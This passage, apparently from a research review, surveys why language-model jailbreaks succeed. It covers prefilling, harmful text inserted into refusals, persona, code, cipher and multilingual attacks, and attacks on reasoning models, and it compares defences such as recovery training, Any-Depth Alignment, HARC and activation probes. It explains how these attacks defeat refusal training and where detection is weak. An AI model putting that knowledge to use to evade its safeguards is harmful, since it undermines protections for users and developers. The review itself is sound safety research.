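where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. In words, once the model is nearly certain of the next token, small changes to the logits can hardly alter its predictions. The proof is short. The sum of squares is at most 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at most 1 − p², where p is the probability of the expected token. Since p is above 1 − ε, that is less than 2ε.

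The next table shows this for an invented vocabulary of two tokens, with ε set to 1 − p. The last column gives the size of the training signal on the expected token's logit. For the usual training loss, −ln p, that size is 1 − p.

| Probability of the expected token | Actual value of ‖A‖² | Bound, 2ε | Training signal, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.032 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
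| 0.99 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Lyu and colleagues then assume a limit on how strongly the model's weights affect its logits, so when ‖A‖ is small, later tokens provide little signal for updating the weights. Each small training step therefore leaves the later predictions nearly as certain as before, and the same argument applies to the next step.

Training on refusals alone gives a model no harmful text to recover from. The predictability argument therefore adds more when applied to preference training, which trains a model to favour a refusal over a harmful reply to the same request. Harmful text does appear in this training, but its later tokens are also predictable, so they give little signal.

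The assumption of near-certainty holds only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models assigned to the tokens of refusals and harmful replies to 256 requests. The averages rose sharply after the first few tokens, then settled at around 0.5. They say this supports a softer version of the assumption, since many words could reasonably come next in ordinary prose.

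The softer version is much weaker. If later tokens have an average probability of 0.5, each still gives half of its maximum signal on average, so fifty of them would add up to 25, compared with at most 3 from three opening tokens. The signals from later tokens may partly cancel out, because nearly all refusals open in the same way but then differ. That would also concentrate training on the opening, but it is a different argument from the one in the proof.

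### Two other explanations of shallow training

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any token is nearly certain. The analysis concerns training that scores whole replies for harm, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Let h be the harm the model's reply will have on average, given the tokens so far. The training signal at position t is then

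signal at t = average over earlier text of Cov( h after token t, ∇ ln p(token t) )

Here ∇ ln p(token t) is the change in the weights that makes the chosen token more likely, and Cov is the covariance, which is zero if the choice of token doesn't affect the expected harm.

Suppose that opening with "I cannot" leads to an expected harm of 0.02 and opening with "Sure" leads to 0.95. Training then strongly favours the refusal. But if every likely word after "Sure, here is how" leaves the expected harm at 0.95, training does not favour any of them over the others. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the position after which the harm is settled, and proves that later positions receive no training signal.

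Real training seems less limited than the paper suggests when it concludes that standard training cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers carry it out. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 for baseline training and 9.0 for a curriculum, which presents training examples in a planned order. If these are natural logarithms, even a reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely. The theorem is correct, but it applies in full only when the opening completely determines how harmful the reply is.

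Young adds a penalty for failing to return to a refusal, which creates a signal at later positions and gives recovery training a theoretical basis. Beyond the harm horizon, the ideal response to the penalty is to add a fixed amount, β, to the log-odds of a word that begins a refusal. With invented numbers, if the base model gives such a word a probability of 0.01, a β of 5 raises it to about 0.60. If the penalty weakens later in the reply, so that β falls to 1.8, the probability rises only to about 0.06.

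Young's analysis also treats the request as fixed. It is consistent with a model whose safety training reaches deep into its replies to familiar requests but is shallow for new ones. Mismatched generalisation could therefore determine how deep the protection goes for a particular request, and a single measurement of depth might not apply to requests in Yoruba or Base64.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) blame the structure of training. They argue that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive signals from many parts of the loss, and that signals for later tokens weaken as they pass through longer chains of context. They define a measure of the signal's size at each position but report no measurements.

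The second half of that argument is doubtful for the transformer models they studied, because the loss at every position passes back through the same number of layers. It would also apply to all fine-tuning, yet developers routinely teach models to write long, well-organised answers. Lyu and colleagues' account at least gives a reason why refusals in particular should need little training after the opening.

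Bach and colleagues' experiments are more useful than their theory. At each step of a reply, they compared the logits of an aligned model and a base model, and penalised tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced the success rate of a 4-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2% and changed most general benchmark scores only slightly. The penalty amplifies existing differences between the two models, so the aligned model probably still favoured safe tokens more than the base model did just after the prefill, but not by enough to stop the harmful reply.

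They also added the penalty to training and tested longer prefills. The attack success rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. These results show that developers can strengthen protection at later tokens, but they don't favor either Lyu and colleagues' or Young's explanation of why that protection was weak.

### Protecting the opening is not enough

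A reply can turn harmful even after a long refusal opening. Lyu and colleagues inserted harmful text partway through refusals of HEx-PHI requests. In more than 75% of cases, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B failed to return to refusing. The failure rate generally rose with the length of the harmful text, but ten tokens could be enough to cause a failure.

Like prefilling, this test requires control over the model's own output. Someone who can only send messages to a chat model cannot write half of its reply, so the rates do not estimate how often refusals turn harmful in ordinary conversations. The rates also tend to overstate the attack's success, because the researchers counted a success whenever the next 50 tokens contained none of a list of refusal phrases, even if the continuation was confused or harmless. Qi and colleagues used a stricter standard for their prefilling results.

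Lyu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further in three ways. The first used only ordinary refusals. The second used recovery training, with harmful text at the start of the reply. For the third, they tried 32 positions within each refusal, found the one where inserted harmful text was most likely to make the rest of the reply harmful, and trained the model to return to a refusal from there. The ranges below cover tests with 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text.

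| Further training | Success with harmful text partway through a refusal | Success with harmful text at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% to 85.8% | 75.3% to 84.3% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 18.4% to 34.3% | 3.8% to 20.9% |
| Recovery from harmful text at any point | 2.7% to 5.9% | 6.5% to 21.2% |

Recovery training carried over only partly to later positions. With 25 tokens of harmful text, the model failed nearly five times as often when the text came partway through the response as when it came at the start. Protecting the opening is not enough, because even an intact refusal has little influence on the model once more recent text contradicts it.

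Mismatched generalisation would also predict this pattern, since the position of the harmful text is another feature that the training examples did not vary. Training at many positions largely closed the gap on Llama-2, but it left Gemma somewhat more vulnerable to prefilling than ordinary recovery training did (13.8% to 29.2%, compared with 7.1% to 22.6%).

The broader training also reduced the success rate of adversarial suffixes against Llama-2 from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 HarmBench requests. Suffixes may therefore depend on the model's failure to correct itself, as in the early-token explanation. But the paper does not report how many harmless requests the trained model refuses, so some of the improvement could come from a greater tendency to refuse from the first word.

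The wider account is difficult to apply to ordinary conversations. If models tend to continue whatever they have begun, a model that starts refusing by itself should normally finish refusing, so autoregressive consistency makes a spontaneous turn towards harm less likely. It explains what happens after the turn, but in these experiments the researchers made the turn by hand.

### Any-Depth Alignment

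Zhang and colleagues accept that safety training is strongest at the start of a reply and try to recreate that start later in the reply. Their defence, Any-Depth Alignment, reuses the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In safety training, a model repeatedly sees a harmful request, then this marker, then a refusal. To predict the first word of that refusal, the model needs information about the harm to be available at the marker.

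When the software inserts the same marker partway through a harmful reply, the model is again at a point where it would normally either comply or refuse. The context now includes its own harmful text, which gives it more information than it had the first time, and it often refuses.

The activations support this explanation. As the text got longer, harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart only at an inserted marker, and became harder to tell apart at the latest word of the reply. Parts of the marker also worked much better than a line break, so the effect does not come simply from interrupting the text. The activations at an ordinary word mainly have to help predict the next word, which may explain why they carry less information about the whole conversation.

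One version of the defence pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the reply so far. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the reply. The other version applies a probe to the activations at the marker, without generating extra text.

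On Gemma-2-9B with 500 tokens of harmful text already in the reply, reinserting the marker led to a refusal in 79.2% to 93.6% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with 47% to 61% for recovery training. The probe caught at least 99.7% of cases. On Claude Sonnet 4, 100 tokens of harmful text had reduced the refusal rate to below 25%, and reinserting the marker raised it to over 95%, even after 500 tokens. Neither version caused many false alarms. On XSTest with Gemma, the reinserted marker led to false alarms in 6.2% of cases and the probe in 0.4%.

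Reinserting the marker worked less well on a small DeepSeek model, while the probe still caught nearly all the harmful replies. Information about harm was present at the marker, but the model did not reliably use it. This resembles the results in low-resource languages, where models often seem to detect harm without refusing.

Further fine-tuning had a similar effect. With 100 tokens of harmful text, a recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate fell from 90% to 10% after only 50 steps of training on harmless instructions. The probe still caught more than 99% after 1,000 steps. Recovery seems to be more fragile than the information it relies on.

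Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks that change only the prompt, using adversarial suffixes and three automated methods that reword the request. On Gemma, the probe cut the average success rate from over 50% to 2%. Recovery training did not help against AutoDAN, one of the rewording methods, which succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained model and 92% against the original.

In these tests the software checked the reply every 25 tokens, and a single alarm at any check counted as a successful defence, so some harmful text could reach the reader before the alarm. When a model's activations are hidden, its developer can still offer the probe version, but outside users can only reinsert the marker, if the company lets them.

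### Visible harm and misread requests

The results on reworded requests show that Any-Depth Alignment can stop a harmful reply even when no one has tampered with its opening. They do not establish that autoregressive consistency caused those replies, because a later check, like recovery training, can catch harm that appears in the reply regardless of why the model started to help.

Such a check depends on the model being able to recognize the harm at that point. The main experiments did not include ciphers, long lists of example dialogues, low-resource languages or conversations that escalate. The check's performance is hardest to predict for escalating conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their probes rated the same harmful answer as more harmless when it followed the earlier conversation, and an inserted marker would also follow that conversation. But their probes used the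 words of the answer, which were much less informative than the marker in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Running both probes on the same Crescendo conversations would be an easy way to test this.

A check of this kind has little to detect in other failures. When example dialogues lead a model to insult someone who asked about opera, or when a model encourages a troubled user's belief that the model is conscious, the reply may not resemble the harmful answers the probe was trained on. The normal reply in these cases would not have been a refusal, so a new start to the reply would not necessarily restore better behaviour.

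Extending autoregressive consistency to the whole conversation would let the wider account cover all jailbreaks, but only because every language model predicts text that fits its context. A model continues from the user's messages as well as from its own words, so on this view a harmful reply continues the pattern set by a role-play prompt or a list of harmful examples. The extended account would not explain why harmful text fits some contexts and refusal fits others, which mismatched generalisation, competing objectives and persona shift each try to explain.

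The narrower version, which concerns text already in the reply, is worth keeping because it can be wrong. Lyu and colleagues supply a suitable measure for testing it, which they used to choose training examples:

margin = ln p(harmful continuation) − ln p(refusal)

A positive margin means that the model favours the harmful continuation. The training used per-token averages so that longer phrases did not automatically score lower. The margin can be computed at each position of a reply produced by an ordinary jailbreak, without inserting anything.

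Suppose the margin is −3 before the first word and rises to 4 after twenty words of harmful text (the numbers are invented). The harmful text is then the main cause of compliance, as it is under prefilling, and the model would probably have refused without it. If the margin is already 4 before the first word, the request or its context has led the model to comply, and consistency only keeps the reply going. The evidence on disguised requests, low-resource languages and escalating conversations points to this second pattern. In those cases the wider account can explain why the model doesn't stop, but not why it started.

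## What the cases have in common and where they differ

For each kind of failure, the table below shows what is known about whether the model detects the harm, which character it plays and where the harm begins. It also lists the fixes that researchers have tested.

| Kind of failure | Does the model register harm in the request? | Does it stay in the Assistant's character? | Where does the harm begin? | Repairs tested |
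|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and ciphers | Apparently not for code; no reliable evidence for ciphers | No evidence | Usually at the start of the reply | Recovery training removed about a third of a code attack's success |
| Many example dialogues | Unclear | No direct evidence | Usually at the start, but no token-by-token evidence | One refusal at the end of the prompt cut success from 63.5% to 4.2% on one model |
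| Role-play and personas | Yes, but the signal fades just before the reply | Often not, if the persona is harmful | At the start, or after an ordinary helpful opening | Activation capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% |
| Low-resource languages | Often, but more weakly than in English | Perhaps less firmly; no test on plain requests | No token-by-token evidence | Extra safety data and added refusal directions helped in some languages |
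| Escalating conversations | Studies disagree | No evidence | In a late answer, often after a normal opening | Circuit breakers cut success by about a sixth; training a decision before each reply helped much more |
| Harmful text after a safe opening | Yes, since the reply begins as a refusal | No evidence | Partway through, where researchers inserted it | Recovery training at many positions cut failures to between 2.7% and 5.9% |

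The character column has the biggest gaps. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) shows what a repair aimed at character might look like. It trains Llama-3.1-8B to suppress unwanted personas, then has another model reword each prompt five times to try to bring them back. Under these rewordings, the suppression score was still 91.5 for an "evil" persona but fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for a sycophantic one. The score measures whether the trait returns, not whether the model would refuse a harmful request.

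The repairs are also hard to compare because the figures come from different models, requests and judges. To find out whether the failures share a cause, researchers have to measure several attacks in the same way.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that answers a harmful request has failed to recognise the harm or has recognised it and not refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. In a summary of the same title on the forum LessWrong, they explain that they chose these positions because models refused harmful requests much less often without the closing markers.

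At each position, the researchers compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered, then checked which group the model's mistakes resembled. Harmful requests that the model answered resembled the harmful group at the end of the request but the harmless group at the end of the prompt, a few tokens later. The activations therefore seem to reflect harm at the first position and the coming refusal or answer at the second. The fading harm signal that Chowdhury and colleagues found in role-play fits this pattern.

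The directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides. To test whether the two directions also have different effects, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

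A reader on LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may do something fairly superficial, making the model produce words of refusal. That would fit the early-token explanation, because it suggests that safety training largely adds a way of speaking. Training a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its harm signal.

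Zhao and colleagues then examined adversarial suffixes, persuasive rewordings and prompt templates. The refusal signal was generally low for these jailbreaks, but the harm signal stayed high for only some of them. The model evidently still recognizes the harm in those cases, but it may not in the others. The slides go further than the paper's own summary by stating without qualification that models identify jailbroken prompts as harmful.

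### Three attacks and one set of measurements

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two directions to compare three very different attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The attacks are DAN, a persona prompt; PAIR, in which a second model rewords the request until the target complies; and CodeAttack, which presents the request as a program to complete. The paper also calculates a harm direction and a refusal direction from the first 32 tokens of replies, to see what happens once the model has started writing.

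| Successful attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Competing objectives or a persona shift would predict the DAN result, since the model has the information but does not refuse. CodeAttack looks more like mismatched generalisation, because its prompts produce activations close to those for harmless requests. PAIR is harder to explain because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present, so the refusal direction cannot be all that determines whether a model refuses.

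During replies to DAN and PAIR, both signals were about as strong as in other harmful replies, yet the model kept writing. This supports Qi and colleagues' view that models do little to correct themselves after the opening of a reply. The comparison somewhat overstates the signals' strength, though, because the researchers measured each attack at the reply token where its signals peaked.

Chua and colleagues then trained models to link the two signals. For a harmful request, the main part of the training minimises

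loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

Here p_harm and p_refusal are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, and m is the level both should reach. As an invented example, suppose m is 0.5 and a persona prompt has a harm value of 0.6 and a refusal value of 0.1. The harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so the training strengthens only the refusal signal. The same rule applies to the opening tokens of the reply. Another term keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

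The next table gives attack success rates on a public set of harmful requests. PAP rewrites a request with persuasive arguments, and DeepInception hides it in nested fictional scenes.

| Model and training | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama, ordinary refusals | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% |
| Llama, HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% |
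| Qwen, original | 74.8% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen, ordinary refusals | 15.7% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen, HARC | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 34.0% |

HARC nearly eliminated the persuasive and fictional attacks but reduced the code attack's success by less than a fifth. Ordinary refusal training on the same data made the code attack more successful on both models. If all four attacks exploited one weakness to different degrees, we would not expect a repair to help so much with three and make the fourth worse.

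Chua and colleagues attribute this to how the loss works, arguing that code prompts barely point along either direction and so give it little to amplify. This is doubtful, because a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are perpendicular. If code prompts had been in the training data, the loss would have pushed on them strongly. They apparently weren't, and the link between the signals carried over only to prompts that resembled the training examples. Mismatched generalisation would then explain why the attack works and why the repair doesn't stop it.

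Defenses can make the code attack less effective. HARC reduced its success rate from 68.8% to 24.2% on Llama-3.1-70B, and preference training reduced it from 35.0% to 15.7% on the smaller Llama model.

### Shared directions and separate features

Two studies from 2024 appear to disagree about whether different jailbreaks work in the same way. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they calculated a jailbreak vector in the same way as a persona vector, by comparing activations for requests with and without the jailbreak.

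Most pairs of vectors had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers then subtracted each vector while the model replied to jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, including jailbreaks of other types. With most of the vectors, fewer than 5% of the attacks still worked on average, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. A vector from a prompt about writing style could even stop attacks that used meaningless suffixes.

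Ball and colleagues took this as evidence of a shared mechanism. But a push towards refusal should stop a harmful reply whatever made the model comply, so a shared remedy is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it seems. They also found that adding the vectors to plain harmful requests caused jailbreaks much more often than adding a random vector did. The vectors clearly affect whether the model refuses, but they may not capture how each prompt affected it.

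They suspected that the shared mechanism was a reduced harm signal. Most of the jailbreaks did reduce it, but the size of the reduction did not predict success. A persona prompt succeeded on 96.9% of requests with the Qwen model but reduced the signal comparatively little. Prompts that hid the request among poetry tasks reduced it more than most jailbreaks did but succeeded only 30% to 63% of the time. The measurement also has a problem, because the main harm vector came from the end-of-instruction marker, where Zhao and colleagues later found a refusal signal instead of a harm signal. An alternative vector, averaged over the whole prompt, generally showed a smaller reduction.

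In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) studied 10,800 jailbreak attempts and reached the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. When the training data included the attack method, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two.

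The researchers then trained probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one method at a time. The probes' average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. They transferred better only in a Mistral model without explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, though they acknowledge that a shared feature might exist in a form their probes could not detect.

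The probes may also have learned to recognise which method a prompt used. Success rates varied so much between methods that a probe could score well this way. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median method worked 4% of the time and the best one 40%. Such a probe would fail on a new method even if all the methods worked the same way inside the model. Training probes on equal numbers of successes and failures from every method would remove this shortcut.

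The two results are compatible, even taken at face value. Ball and colleagues intervened on the model's behaviour as it replied, while Kirch and colleagues tried to predict success from the prompt. Different prompts could disturb the model in different ways and still lead to the same weak refusal signal. Chua and colleagues' results suggest something like this for DAN and CodeAttack, although PAIR is an exception.

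The studies also cover only some of the cases. Ball and colleagues included personas, split-up requests and a prompt with a few examples, but left out Base64, ROT13 and conversations with several turns. Kirch and colleagues included prompts with several example dialogues and words spelled with substitute characters. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that jailbreak prompts can be distinguished from harmless ones in a model's early layers. However, most of its jailbreak prompts were personas and explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, so a classifier could recognise their style without detecting harm.

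This work largely omits low-resource languages, escalating conversations and harmful text after a refusal. *TERM* (2026) compares defences using identical attack prompts, including persona, cipher and multilingual attacks. Researchers could use the same design to compare what happens inside the model.

### Where reasoning models refuse

Most of these studies used models that begin their answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which the user may not see, and then its answer. The probability of both is

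p(thought, answer | request) = p(thought | request) × p(answer | request, thought)

The "first tokens" can therefore mean the start of the thought or the start of the answer. An attack could succeed by changing the thought that comes before the answer, even if the answer's usual opening stays the same.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested how much a model's thought affects its answer. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests and generated five thoughts per request and five answers per thought. Answers to the same request varied much less when they followed the same thought, so the outcome is not always settled before the model starts thinking.

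The researchers then chose 32 requests per model for which the outcome depended strongly on the thought, and restarted the model after each sentence of that thought. In a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the opening sentence often determined the outcome. For one question about fraud, the model refused every time its thought began by noting that someone was asking the question, but nearly always complied when the thought began as if the model itself were trying to work out how to commit the crime.

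This looks partly like a persona effect in the first sentence, because the wording changes who seems to be thinking. Persona doesn't explain all of it, since another first-person opening led mostly to refusals. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was trained specifically to reason about safety rules, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), from a Princeton team, found less sign of deliberation. Probes trained on the activations at the first token of the thought predicted whether four models would eventually refuse, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. Knowing only which word that token was proved almost useless for prediction. After the first 20% of the thought, different continuations seldom changed the outcome. For 70% to 97% of the requests, the majority result was the same whether or not the models were allowed to think.

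The two studies differ partly because they examined different requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-level test used only requests for which the thought made a difference, while Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests. Also, a probe can predict a result that is not necessarily fixed. Many requests may be easy to classify, and deciding early on those would not be a failure.

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. Both kinds of model showed similar refusal signals while reading a harmful request, but in the reasoning models the signals dropped at the first token of the thought. The drop was large for the Llama pair and much smaller for one of the two Qwen pairs. Forcing the thought to start with the word "Safety" reduced attack success from 49.2% to 20.1% on one model and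 from 37.4% to 4.5% on another.

The opening clearly matters in these models, but the forced word did not restore a displaced refusal, since most thoughts began with "Okay" or "Alright" even when the model went on to refuse. These models therefore need a different version of the early-token explanation, in which the opening affects how the model then considers the request.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) places the failure at the end of the thinking instead of the beginning. In many poorly aligned reasoning models, its probes found a strong intention to refuse throughout the thinking, then a sharp drop at the last tokens before the answer. This may differ from Yang and colleagues' result because they took their refusal directions from related chat models, or because the models themselves differ. Either way, "the first few tokens" no longer identifies one place where refusal fails.

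### Training models to reason about safety rules

OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. Training starts with examples of this reasoning and continues with reinforcement learning. Developers can use a strong reasoning model to write the examples for a weaker one.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied this second use with seven teacher models and six students. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers. In those answers, their token predictions were on average closer, by KL divergence, to those of the model they had started from. Qi and colleagues had found similar closeness in the later tokens of harmful replies. However, Pathmanathan and Huang averaged over the whole text, so their result does not show where the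 old behaviour returned.

They used the finding to build a filter. The student wrote eight answers, and the filter chose the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. On average, this reduced attack success by 28.2% on DAN prompts, 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The gains persisted after reinforcement learning, but scores on general tests fell by about 8% to 11%. A safe answer was often among the eight, which also shows that a model can be able to answer safely but not do so reliably.

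Yang and colleagues compared their own defence, SafeToken, with STAR-1 and found that the results varied with the type of attack. SafeToken places one trained token at the start of the thought and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. STAR-1 retrains the whole model on about 1,000 examples of reasoning from safety rules. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Defence | Plain harmful requests | Adversarial suffixes | WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
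|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 62.0% | 50.8% | 5.2% |
| SafeToken | 2.2% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| STAR-1 | 0.3% | 3.8% | 7.8% | 25.2% |

Changing one token removed 94% of the successes on plain requests but only 54% to 59% of those on jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts often act earlier, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful. Failing to recognise harm would then be a different problem from failing at the opening of the response, but they did not test this idea. Training the same token on jailbreak prompts might also close the gap.

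STAR-1 did much better against jailbreaks but led to more refusals of harmless requests. On the harder requests that Ri and colleagues used, it reduced attack success on Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 41.0%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. On gpt-oss-20b, however, attack success rose from 26.5% to 71.7%. STAR-1's examples seem to have undone some of the deliberative training that model already had.

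*RAPO* (2026) treats each safety judgement in a model's reasoning as an example that the model learns from before it answers. If this is right, reasoning about safety works much like many-shot jailbreaking in reverse. RAPO trains models to do more safety analysis when a request is riskier. In Ri and colleagues' tests, it reduced attack success on one model from 70.6% to 17.7% but more than doubled refusals of harmless requests, to 49.9%. On Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model, both rates rose.

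These mixed results are a reason to be cautious about the idea that longer reasoning makes safety training deeper. Ri and colleagues found that most defences made models either more or less likely to refuse requests of every kind. When a thought switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, the switch had no significant effect on the answer in 71% to 92% of cases.

### Screening requests and replies

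A separate classifier can block a harmful exchange no matter how the reply begins. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that classifiers on the input and output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5%. No single jailbreak technique got answers to all ten test questions. False alarms on real traffic rose slightly, and the system needed moderately more computing power.

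These classifiers do not depend on an opening refusal, but they too can fail on kinds of input that their training did not include. Adding more kinds of transformed text to their training data generally made them more robust.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds probes that read the protected model's activations. At a setting that blocked only 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly as robust as separate classifiers that read the whole exchange. Combining the two kinds improved robustness and reduced the compute required. Such a probe has an advantage with ciphers because it uses what the protected model has already decoded. It may be less useful when that model represents the request as harmless.

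How much a detector could help depends on the attack. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal in Qwen2, and it correctly classified 75% of persuasive jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for the separate classifier Llama Guard 3. The signal in Qwen2 therefore contained useful information that Llama Guard 3 missed. Chua and colleagues' results suggest that a detector reading only the prompt would do worse on code attacks, although one that also read the reply might catch some of them.

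A classifier's success says little about why the main model complied. It also depends on someone having defined the harm in advance.

### Rival explanations or different levels

Much of the disagreement between the explanations arises because they answer different questions. Mismatched generalisation explains why training did not teach the model to refuse a certain kind of input. Persona shift and competing objectives describe how the context affects the model during a conversation. The early-token explanation identifies where in the text protection fails. All of these could apply to a request in Swahili, if training in English left the model with a weaker Assistant persona in Swahili that seldom begins a refusal.

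For requests that a model ought to refuse, a simple chain connects them:

p(refusal) = p(harm registered) × p(refusal starts | harm registered) × p(refusal continues | refusal starts)

Multiplying the three factors leaves out refusals given for other reasons and later recovery, but it shows why repairs can fail. If each factor is normally 0.98, the refusal rate is 94%. A code attack that lowers only the first factor, to 0.30, reduces the rate to about 29%. Raising the last factor to 1 would then add less than one percentage point. The last factor does need repair when harmful text is inserted into a refusal.

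The best argument for a single account is that nearly all these attacks end with the same weak refusal signal at the boundary between prompt and reply. Zhao and colleagues found refusal represented at that boundary, Ri and colleagues' probes became accurate near it, and Ball and colleagues could stop many kinds of attack with one vector. A supporter could add that the weakness always comes from incomplete training, whether the training missed a language, a role or a position in the reply. But then any successful attack would count as proof of a gap. The account is informative only if it predicts which new training data will protect against which attack, and by how much.

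The best evidence for several causes is that some repairs help against one attack but not another. HARC worked against rewording and fiction but not much against code. Adding preference training to HARC on Qwen had the reverse effect. The success rate of the code attack fell from 34% to 19%, while that of PAIR rose from 14% to 35% and that of persuasion from 4% to 27%. A single weakness that varies only in strength can't easily explain these opposite effects. However, each figure comes from one training run, and the pattern did not appear on Llama, where the combination reduced the success rates of all four attacks.

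The evidence suggests that these jailbreaks have several causes, which often lead to the same failure to refuse. This explanation applies only where the model should refuse, and some persona jailbreaks instead corrupt an answer that should have been helpful.
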